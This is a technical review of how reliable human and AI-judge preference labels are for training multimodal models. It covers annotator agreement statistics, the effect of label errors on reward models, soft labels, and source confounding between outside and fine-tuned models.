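Cai and Li tested this on text with 400 simulated users, who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the choice when a simulated user was attentive, and otherwise the choice was random. Cai and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, either on all the choices or on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original.

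| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All users | Most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mostly careful, one fifth careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies continuously | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mostly careful, one fifth careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies continuously | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in every case, though only by a point in the last. It relies on a gap between the models, so when both responses came from the same model, it left the win rate at 59%. Removing the users who really were careless would have raised it to 67%.

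The method can't distinguish a careless user from a careful one with unusual taste. Suppose model A writes longer answers and most people like them. A user who reads everything closely but values brevity might pick A only half the time, and Cai and Li's formula would give her an attentiveness of 0. They suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when preferences for the two models vary. But one reward model determined the preferences of all their simulated users, so the experiment couldn't show how many careful people the filter would remove. The filter also keeps the users whose choices are best predicted by which model wrote each response, so it could make source confounding worse.

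### AI judges

An AI judge costs far less than a human annotator, but whether it can replace one depends on how often the two would make the same choices. *MM-RLHF* tested GPT-4o on 170 pairs, counting it as correct when it agreed with the human ranking.

| Type of prompt | Pairs on which GPT-4o agreed | Prompts on which it agreed about every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 95% | 90% |
| Video | 80% | 60% |
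| Safety | 72% | 33% |
| Multiple choice | 69% | 20% |
| Short answer | 56% | 40% |
| Overall | 74% | 50% |

GPT-4o did little better than chance at judging short responses. A plausible reason is that short responses often differ only in one fact about the image, so a judge that misreads the image will choose the wrong one. Long responses differ in many ways, and a judge can often find the better one without checking every detail.

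The 95% is surprising, because the *MM-RLHF* team argues that people are needed partly to catch small errors in long responses. Chance may partly explain it, since the team sampled only about ten prompts per category. Multimodal RewardBench has much larger samples of long responses. On 623 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, GPT-4o chose the correct one 62.6% of the time. On 654 pairs where both were correct or both incorrect, it matched the human preference 69.0% of the time. The best judges scored 72% on the whole benchmark. Yasunaga and colleagues had removed pairs without a majority verdict, which should have made the remaining ones relatively easy. The 95% therefore probably overstates how well GPT-4o judged long responses in general.

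All of the *MM-RLHF* figures also treat the project's own annotators as correct. If the annotators made mistakes on 10% of pairs, a perfect judge would score only 90%. A judge trained on the same annotators' choices also has an advantage. The team's reward model scored 85%, well ahead of GPT-4o, but on another benchmark with labels from elsewhere it averaged only about 50%, against 62% for GPT-4o. It had evidently learned something specific to the *MM-RLHF* data, possibly the kinds of prompts, the annotators' habits or both.

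For their Align Anything data set, Ji and colleagues measured how consistent annotators' preferences were on more kinds of material. They sampled 100 pairs of responses from each of eight subtasks and had ten annotators compare them. Their annotators also tried a procedure with written feedback that criticized each response and suggested improvements.

| Subtask | Agreement without written feedback | Agreement with written feedback |
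|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Questions about images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Questions about video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Questions about audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Generating images | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Generating mixed text and images | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Generating video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Generating audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Agreement was about 10 to 15 points lower on every subtask that went beyond text. Ji and colleagues present this as an analysis of agreement between humans and AI, but they label the results "human preference agreement". The figures suggest that images, video and audio make comparisons harder for any judge, but they don't show how well an AI judge would do alone, because people and AI models produced the data set's labels together. Written feedback helped most with questions about images, probably because it makes an annotator look for specific faults.

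### Newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judges have improved since. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in models that read images, compared GPT-5's labels with human ones and found an agreement of 0.68, corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 agreed more closely with two other recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.82) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.83). The researchers take the agreement among models as further evidence that GPT-5 is reliable and unbiased, but it could equally mean that the three models share tendencies that people don't have.

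Other recent tests come from outside multimodal preference data. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI output, experts reviewed 32 comparisons without seeing the verdicts of the AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They agreed with the judge on whether the AI's output had lost in 23 comparisons (72%). The researchers cite a 64.7% rate of agreement between people on related judgments. With only 32 comparisons, the judge's true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

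*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also found, across 30 questions, that AI judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But it compared the judges with the majority vote of the human annotators, which the researchers warn favours the judges. Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time. Their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time, so a judge who is also right 80% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases. The judge's agreement rate is higher even though it is no more accurate than a human annotator. In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human majority differed on completeness seven times, and Gemini was stricter every time. Over a large data set, a consistent difference like that would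 make the standard for completeness stricter than the human one.

Changing the judge can also change the result. In *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants in materials science, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed only 32% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from ties. On one set of 50 comparisons, Pro declared 36 and Flash 5. Reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict about 24% of the time on average. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

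On some tasks, current AI judges can therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. None of these four studies repeats the most important test for multimodal data, which is whether a judge can tell two similar responses apart by a small detail in an image.

### Arguments for and against human annotators

*MM-RLHF* bases its case for human annotators on examples of GPT-4o's ranking errors. In one, a geometry question asked for the length of a side without giving enough information to calculate it. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of their wrong answers first. The human annotator noted that the question had no solution. In another, a question asked about something that didn't appear in the high-resolution image. Several models answered it, and GPT-4o favoured the answer closest to its own interpretation. In a third, GPT-4o overlooked small visual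 errors in a few phrases of long, nearly identical responses.

These are real weaknesses, and they all arise because a judge can't correct a mistake it would make itself. But the team chose the examples to illustrate its point, so they don't show how often judges fail this way, and newer judges may do better.

The team also reports that training on its human-ranked pairs worked far better than having the model write eight responses and using reward models to rank them. But this comparison changed the responses as well as the rankers. The human-ranked responses came from larger outside models, while the reward models ranked responses from the 7-billion-parameter model being trained, which sometimes got all eight wrong. Better responses could explain much of the difference, even if the human rankings were no more accurate.

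The *MM-RLHF* team accepts that the cost of human annotators makes its approach hard to scale, and suggests combining people with its reward model in future. Human annotators may also be inattentive. Zhang and colleagues say that crowd workers commonly favour speed over care, and Cai and Li expect users to read long, detailed responses less closely. If so, people will be least reliable on the responses in which small errors are easiest to miss. The *MM-RLHF* team says that even skilled annotators find such responses hard to tell apart. The 40% of examples with flawed reasoning in Multimodal RewardBench also suggest that few annotators know enough to judge every subject users ask about.

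Developers could sensibly use automatic checks for questions with an answer key, AI judges where they have matched people on similar material, and people for flawed questions and fine visual detail. Developers would still need people to label a sample from every category, because that is the only way to find out where the AI judge fails.

### When the rubric leaves room

Where a rubric gives no answer, even a careful annotator has to use their own judgement. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "discretion", a term from law, where judges have to weigh conflicting principles. They sort pairs of responses into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, principles favour different responses. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either response.

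They applied this to two text-only data sets of human choices about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH. GPT-4o judged which response better followed each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed, the human choice went against them 28.9% of the time in HH and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models trained on HH went against them in about 22% of cases, so they had learned much of the same behaviour.

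Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary, which may be unfair to the annotators. The 21 principles came from a different project, so the annotators weren't trying to follow them, and GPT-4o could have misjudged some of the pairs. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when it acted as the annotator, which is unsurprising because it had also decided what the consensus was.

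The conflicts matter more for a rubric like M2-omni's, which lists qualities without ranking them. Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs, and in 200 of them one response is more faithful and the other richer. If one team of annotators prefers the faithful response in 80% of these conflicts and another team in 30%, their labels will favour it in 160 and 60 pairs respectively. The two teams could label the other 800 pairs identically, but those pairs contain no conflict between faithfulness and richness, so the model will learn which to put first mostly from the 200. The developers' choice of team therefore largely determines which quality the model prioritises.

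Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did, makes choices between conflicting qualities more consistent by giving the researchers' priorities more weight. A single AI judge also makes these choices more consistent, but its priorities come largely from the company that trained it. In either case, developers who have kept separate judgments for each quality can identify those priorities by counting how often each quality determines the preferred response when two conflict.

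## How reliable the choices are: agreement, error and real disagreement

A preference pair is a useful training example only if another careful annotator, or the same one a week later, would probably make the same choice. Developers can test this by giving several people the same pairs, or by showing one person a pair twice. When the choices differ, the reason matters, because a training method that handles careless clicks well may do poorly with an error that most annotators miss.

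### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. It is easy to understand, but two people who never read the responses would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator picked each label at their usual rate but ignored the content. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

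Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each with one response from the fine-tuned model and one from an outside model, and agree on 80. If each picks the outside model half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If each picks the outside model 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

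| Each annotator picks the outside model | Both pick the outside model | Both pick the fine-tuned model | They disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 80% of the time | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.375 |
| 90% of the time | 80 | 0 | 20 | −0.11 |

Raw agreement is 80% in every row, but it is less informative when annotators choose one model much more often than the other. If they choose both equally often, then when one annotator prefers the fine-tuned model's response, the other agrees 40 times out of 50. If they choose the outside model 80% of the time, the other agrees 10 times out of 20, and if they choose it 90% of the time, the other never agrees. These are the pairs where human judgment adds something, since a script could always pick the outside model.

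Even careful annotators can have a low kappa. If the outside model is much better, they will nearly always choose it, and kappa will depend on a few exceptions. *PairPref* (2026), a text-only benchmark, contains an extreme case in which two people checked whether 400 requests were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and their rejections didn't overlap. They agreed 97.75% of the time, yet kappa works out at −0.01. On another question both accepted all 400, which makes the expected agreement 100% and leaves kappa undefined. Developers should therefore publish the raw agreement, kappa and each model's share of wins together.

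Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, and weighted kappa treats a near miss on a graded scale as less serious than a complete reversal. Krippendorff's alpha handles both situations, as well as missing judgments:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the table's 80% row, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Test-retest consistency instead measures how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again later.

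### Agreement on images, audio and video

Few studies report how often people agree when choosing between responses from models that read images, and most of the published figures come from benchmarks or small checks on a new method. Guo and colleagues give no agreement figures for M2-omni. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) is one of the better sources, with 30,000 votes collected from a public site where people ask two anonymous models about an image. Three experts from a group of four doctoral students also judged 100 of these comparisons. *WildVision* (2024) describes a similar check by two experts on another voting site.

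The other two figures come from paid or expert annotators. For *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), three experts compared each pair of long reports that combined text and images. For *LPOI* (2025), three crowd workers compared each pair of answers about an image and chose the more accurate and reliable one.

| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Users and experts | 72% without ties, 56% with ties |
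| Chou and colleagues | Experts and other experts | 77% without ties, 59% with ties |
| *WildVision* | Users and experts | 72.5% |
| *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | Experts and other experts | 69.8% |
| *LPOI* | Crowd workers | Alpha of 0.63 to 0.82 |

Counting ties lowers agreement because annotators then have three possible answers. The crowd workers' alpha is high, but they answered a narrow question and saw only 80 image questions, so the estimate is rough.

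Narrow questions also seem to help annotators agree about audio and video. In *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), annotators compared captions of audio or video on accuracy, completeness and whether the caption included material from a distractor. They agreed with each other 93% of the time for audio and 90% for video. But they had reference descriptions of the target and the distractor, so they could check a caption against those instead of relying on what they saw or heard. Annotators of ordinary preference data usually have no such reference.

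Choices between generated images can be fairly consistent too. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), annotators compared 160 pairs of images, with three judgments per pair. They were unanimous on 73.8% of pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.690. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, made the task harder by pairing a correct but unusual image with a familiar-looking wrong one. In one example, the image has to show an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach, while the wrong one shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Six annotators judged 900 such pairs from the ProtoBias benchmark, with an average weighted kappa of 0.681 between them.

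Even at that level of agreement, the majority picked the correct image in only 91% of animal pairs, 86% of pairs showing people and 82% of object pairs. Annotators can agree on a wrong answer, especially when it looks right at first glance.

Roy and colleagues' results also show how kappa can mislead. On the object pairs, an automatic scorer trained for this task picked the correct image 98% of the time and GPT-5 only 54%, yet GPT-5 had the higher kappa with the human majority, 0.265 against 0.178. If the majority always chose one of the two images, the trained scorer matched it on about 84% of pairs and GPT-5 on about 65%. The scorer's kappa is low despite this because both it and the majority nearly always chose the correct image, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 81%. Roy and colleagues describe the scorer's agreement with people as modest, but this imbalance in the choices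 explains much of the low kappa.

### Does seeing the picture settle the argument?

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people disagree less when they can look at a photograph instead of reading about it. For each of 225 statements, five annotators judged whether a caption supported it, contradicted it or left it open. The same five later judged each statement against the photograph the caption described.

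The photographs didn't clearly reduce disagreement. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels split, averaged 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15. Disagreement fell on 63 statements and rose on 85. The annotators stayed confident when they disagreed. On a six-point scale, their confidence averaged about 5.4 when all five chose the same label and 4.7 when they split three to two.

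The amounts may be different for choices between two responses, because this was not a preference task. Riedler and colleagues also chose statements that an earlier data set had labelled neutral, because switching from caption to photograph is especially likely to affect those. But people evidently can look at the same photograph and confidently reach opposite conclusions, so asking annotators how sure they are won't reliably identify the disputed pairs.

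### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a text-only study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, had people compare two responses to their own past questions. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had originally called one response much better, and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

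With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. If we ignore ties, 68% is what we would see if each choice had an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes and the same reliability would also agree 68% of the time. Most of the disagreement in the image studies, where annotators agreed roughly 70% of the time, could therefore come from each person's own inconsistency rather than from differences in taste.

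Developers could check whether annotators judge consistently by repeating some pairs, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that in widely used preference data the same person rarely judges the same output twice. They found some repeats in PRISM, a text-only data set in which people rated responses from 1 to 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first annotator had no real opinion, while the second had reasons both to like the answer, as balanced, and to dislike it, as evasive.

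These cases were selected because the ratings differed, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they do suggest that annotators who are forced to choose sometimes report a preference they didn't have before being asked. If both responses are routine greetings, for example, collecting more votes won't reveal which one people want.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may choose wrongly or disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose a user photographs a bird and asks what it is. One response correctly says it is a sparrow, and the other names a different species and adds a paragraph about its habits. An annotator might pick the wrong response because she clicked without looking, can't tell the birds apart, or doesn't know whether the rubric puts accuracy above detail. If both responses had named the bird correctly, she might still disagree with a colleague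 because she likes the extra paragraph more.

| Cause | More labels | Training | A better rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Helps if the mistakes are random | Helps somewhat, along with supervision | Helps little |
| Missing expertise | Doesn't help if most annotators make the same mistake | Helps, or developers can hire specialists | Helps a little, by saying what to check |
| Ambiguous rubric | Reveals the split but doesn't resolve it | Helps if it teaches a shared reading | Fixes it |
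| Difference in taste | Measures the split more precisely | Only teaches people to set their taste aside | Can overrule taste but not remove it |

Repeating pairs helps identify carelessness, because a careless annotator will contradict herself, but it doesn't identify the other causes of disagreement. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both be perfectly consistent. Asking annotators for their reasons can expose that kind of difference.

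Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how common each cause is in two text-only data sets with several human judgments per pair. By their definition, which left out pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. The main causes, apart from disputes about refusals, are listed below.

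| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That seems right for these data, though they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. A developer could settle many disputes about length by stating in the rubric how long an answer should be. The proportions of disagreement due to preference and to mistakes may differ for images, where annotators have to search a picture to check a claim and errors are presumably easier to miss.

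*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which has a pattern that a model can learn. This can help or hurt preference training, because a model can learn a systematic error as easily as a shared taste.

### What errors do to training

Suppose people who judged carefully would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, A will then win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time in the data, and a reward model that fits the data will learn a gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

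| True preference for A | Observed preference | True reward gap | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Flipped labels shrink the inferred gap between two responses most when the preference is clearest. If 10% of labels are flipped, the inferred gap is still about four fifths of the true one when the true preference is 60%, but less than half when it is 99%. The inferred gap can never exceed log 9, or about 2.2, so a dangerous response can't look very much worse than a mediocre one.

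However, random flips don't reverse the order. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the response that most people prefer still wins more often, and more data will make that clearer. A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the model, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. That is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels, since half of random answers are right by chance.

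Errors that consistently favor one kind of response are more harmful than random errors. Suppose response A is plain and faithful, while response B is fluent but contains a hallucination. Suppose also that annotators choose A 90% of the time when they notice the hallucination, but only 20% when they miss it.

| Annotators who miss the hallucination | A's share of choices | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
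| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 41% | −0.36 |

If enough annotators miss the error, the reward model learns to prefer the hallucinated response, and collecting ten times as many labels would only strengthen that preference. Majority voting makes the problem worse: if three independent annotators each have a 41% chance of choosing the accurate response, the majority will choose it only 37% of the time.

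Two studies give reason to expect errors of this kind. On Chou and colleagues' site, length swayed voters most when they had asked for a caption, a task in which every extra detail may be wrong. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that annotators had to uncover the words with the mouse, and found that they disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. If annotators also do this with image descriptions, they will miss a hallucination in the last paragraph more often than one in the first.

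In the text-only PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the more consistent half did. The scale may explain part of this gap, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

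### Preventing and detecting errors

Hiding the names of the models is standard practice in careful comparisons, and Chou and colleagues' voters didn't know which models had answered them. Agreement figures from such studies can't show how much this helps, because no annotator saw the names. But hiding them takes almost no effort, so developers have little reason not to.

A simple example shows the benefit of random left-right order. Suppose 20% of annotators always click on the left-hand response, and the rest prefer the outside model 60% of the time. If the outside model is always on the left, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68% of comparisons. With random order, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 10% = 58%. The careless clicks remain, but they no longer favor one model and only shrink the reward gap. de Langis and colleagues found no general preference for the first or second position among their annotators,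 so the benefit may often be small. The precaution matters more for AI judges, because order strongly affected them in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. But checks need an obvious right answer, so someone can pass them all and still overlook a small hallucination. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed. Filtering users by estimated attentiveness, as Cai and Li propose, could also remove careful people with unusual tastes.

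*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two texts were, combines three checks that preference projects could copy. Several annotators rated the same pairs, to measure disagreement between people. Each annotator also saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two texts in reverse order, to measure their own consistency. Finally, each annotator saw some pairs of identical texts, to detect failure to read.

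The study also reports a looser measure of agreement. Two annotators' ratings of overall similarity on a five-point scale were within one point of each other 78.1% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both picked numbers at random. Reports of "majority consensus" can also overstate agreement, because three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, even if they choose at random. *Aligned Machine* (2026), which collected human judgments about the similarity of texts and images, reports a majority consensus on 75.7% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.056 for pairs with two annotations and 0.077 for those with three.

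Labeling every pair more than once is expensive. If errors are random, a developer may do just as well by spending the money on new pairs, since training averages over the whole data set. Relabeling a sample of pairs is enough to estimate the error rate.

### What experts and clearer instructions add

Expert review helps most when there is a fact to check. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare 5,651 pairs of text reports, with three judgments per pair. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was highest for law (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476), and lowest for the arts (0.348) and daily life (0.371).

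On ordinary questions about images, experts may not add much. In Chou and colleagues' sample, users agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other. These experts were doctoral students, who presumably know no more than anyone else about many of the images users upload. Experts checked the work of *MM-RLHF*'s annotators for a different reason, to enforce a common standard.

A model can match expert labels more often than the experts agree with each other, so the *Query-Specific Rubrics* paper is too pessimistic when it treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Those experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If they split two to one on the rest, a model that always predicted the majority would match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, an automatic evaluator matched the experts'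 majority on 73.5% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 69.8%.

The evidence for clearer instructions is stronger. Yasunaga and colleagues found that advising annotators to focus on major errors helped with both comparisons and correctness judgments. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Part of that gain may come from annotators ignoring small faults, which is sensible if the faults are ambiguous but risky if they are small hallucinations.

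### Dropping disputed pairs

Developers often discard pairs that annotators found close or couldn't agree on. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the three annotators gave three different answers or most of them called it a tie, and Jin and colleagues removed instances with conflicting preferences from Omni-Reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only 291 of the 821 judgments that passed its quality checks, keeping those in which a participant had called one response much better. Its reward model's 72.8% accuracy therefore describes only clear preferences, about a third of the data. Even those preferences are not very stable if people repeat them only 74% of the time.

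Filtering by agreement removes many errors, but it also removes hard cases. Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs, each judged by three annotators. In 900 pairs, the difference is obvious, and each annotator has a 95% chance of choosing correctly. In the other 100, one response contains a subtle hallucination, and each annotator has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. If the developers keep only unanimous pairs and the errors are independent, about 772 of the obvious pairs remain but only about 25 of the subtle ones. Pairs with subtle hallucinations fall from 10% of the data to 3%, and the annotators chose the wrong response in about half of those that remain.

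Disputed pairs would be better sent to someone with more time or better knowledge than filtered out. That person could zoom in on the image, find the disputed object and record a verdict. Filtering is reasonable for pairs with no meaningful difference, such as two equally good greetings, but the vote alone doesn't distinguish those from pairs with a subtle error.

### Keeping the votes

Instead of discarding a disputed pair or reducing it to a majority verdict, developers can train on the share of votes, known as a soft label. If a fraction p of annotators preferred response A, the reward-model loss becomes:

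L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Here d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. A two-to-one vote for A gives p = 2/3 and a target d of log 2, or about 0.69. If the majority verdict is used instead, p is 1 and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart.

Training on every vote as a separate example has the same effect, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried it on their text-only data. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the reward model's average confidence in the chosen response was 0.67 when trained on all votes and 0.79 when trained on majority verdicts. But both versions were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, so training on all votes lowered confidence overall without helping the model tell the two apart. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at recognizing disputed pairs.

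Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models at once. If 70% of annotators prefer A, reward models with 70% of the total weight should also prefer A. They prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In their experiments, these groups of models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single reward model that always picks a side. Developers could train a separate language model on each reward model and let users choose between them, or show several answers.

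Calibrating a group of reward models to annotators' vote shares suits differences in taste, such as whether a caption should be playful. It doesn't suit errors, because a vote share doesn't distinguish a minority taste from a missed mistake. If a third of annotators overlook an invented dog and prefer the description that mentions it, a perfectly calibrated group will give a third of its weight to reward models with the same preference. Vote shares are also crude with three votes per pair, since three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time even when opinion is evenly divided.

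## When the two responses come from different models: learning authorship instead of quality

Even when annotators' choices are perfectly reliable, source confounding can make a model learn the outside model's style instead of its accuracy. This can happen if the two models write in recognizably different styles, one of them wins more often, and training uses any feature that predicts the winner.

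Suppose a user photographs a departure board and asks when the next train to Leeds leaves. The outside model reads the board correctly and puts the time in bold above a short list of later trains. The fine-tuned model misreads a digit and answers in one plain sentence. The annotator picks the first response because the time is right. Training on that choice can easily teach the fine-tuned model to use bold type and add a list, but it may not improve the model's ability to read small digits, in which case users would get wrong times in a more convincing layout.

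### What authorship alone is worth

Suppose the outside model wins 800 of 1,000 pairs. A learner that recognizes authorship and nothing else can score every outside response higher than its rival by the same amount, d. Its average loss is:

L = −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d)

With d = 0, the loss is 0.693. It falls to its minimum of 0.500 when σ(d) = 0.8, which is at d of about 1.39. The learner then ranks 80% of the pairs correctly without using the images.

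| Outside model's share of wins | Best score difference | Lowest loss from authorship alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.611 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 |
| 100% | No limit | Approaches 0 |

With DPO and β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 requires moving the two responses' log-probabilities about 14 nats further apart. If each response has a hundred tokens, changing each token's probability by about 7% is enough.

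The 200 pairs that the fine-tuned model won limit how much it learns from authorship. DPO weights each pair by σ(−margin), so once the model has learned authorship, each of the 800 pairs it lost has a weight of 0.2 and each of the 200 it won has a weight of 0.8. The weights in each group add up to 160, so their opposite effects on style cancel out. The loss can then fall further only if the model learns something else, such as which response misread the board.

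If the outside model wins every pair, no pair counteracts the learned preference for its responses, and the margin can grow until the model being trained learns very little more from differences in content.

### How recognizable models are

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested the first premise on text-only responses. They trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each model. On new responses, it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With only two models, accuracy was at least 97.2%.

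Layout explains only part of this, so removing the headings doesn't hide which model wrote a response. When the researchers kept the formatting marks and replaced all the words, accuracy was 73.1%. When another model paraphrased the responses, it was still 91.4%. In a separate test with four smaller models, asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

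Some pairs of models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy at distinguishing two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. Training on the same example answers also reduces the differences. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy for that pair fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A fine-tuned model that has learned from the outside model's answers may therefore be harder to distinguish from it. Short answers about images, such as "four", also leave less room for differences in style.

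The second premise usually holds because developers deliberately pick a stronger outside model. They have good reason to, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of text-only training, found that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones.

### Whether training picks up the style

The third premise follows from the loss, which rewards any feature that predicts the choice. Whether a real model relies on style is an empirical question. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly, but its experiments used only text, and a reward model, instead of people, chose between the responses.

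One experiment used 60,000 prompts, each with one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B, a weaker model. In one data set, a reward model picked the winner, and Gemma won about 70% of the time. The other data set had the same responses, but Gemma's was always marked as chosen. Llama-2-7B was trained on each data set, and GPT-4o mini compared its answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The table also includes runs in which both responses came from one model.

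| Training pairs | Win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.57% | 8.90% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.26% | 6.68% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model's choice | 14.13% | 10.55% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model's choice, widest gap | 16.20% | 11.98% |
| Two responses from Gemma | 15.89% | 11.57% |
| Two responses from Mistral | 15.49% | 10.42% |
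| Two responses from Llama itself | 22.36% | 16.67% |

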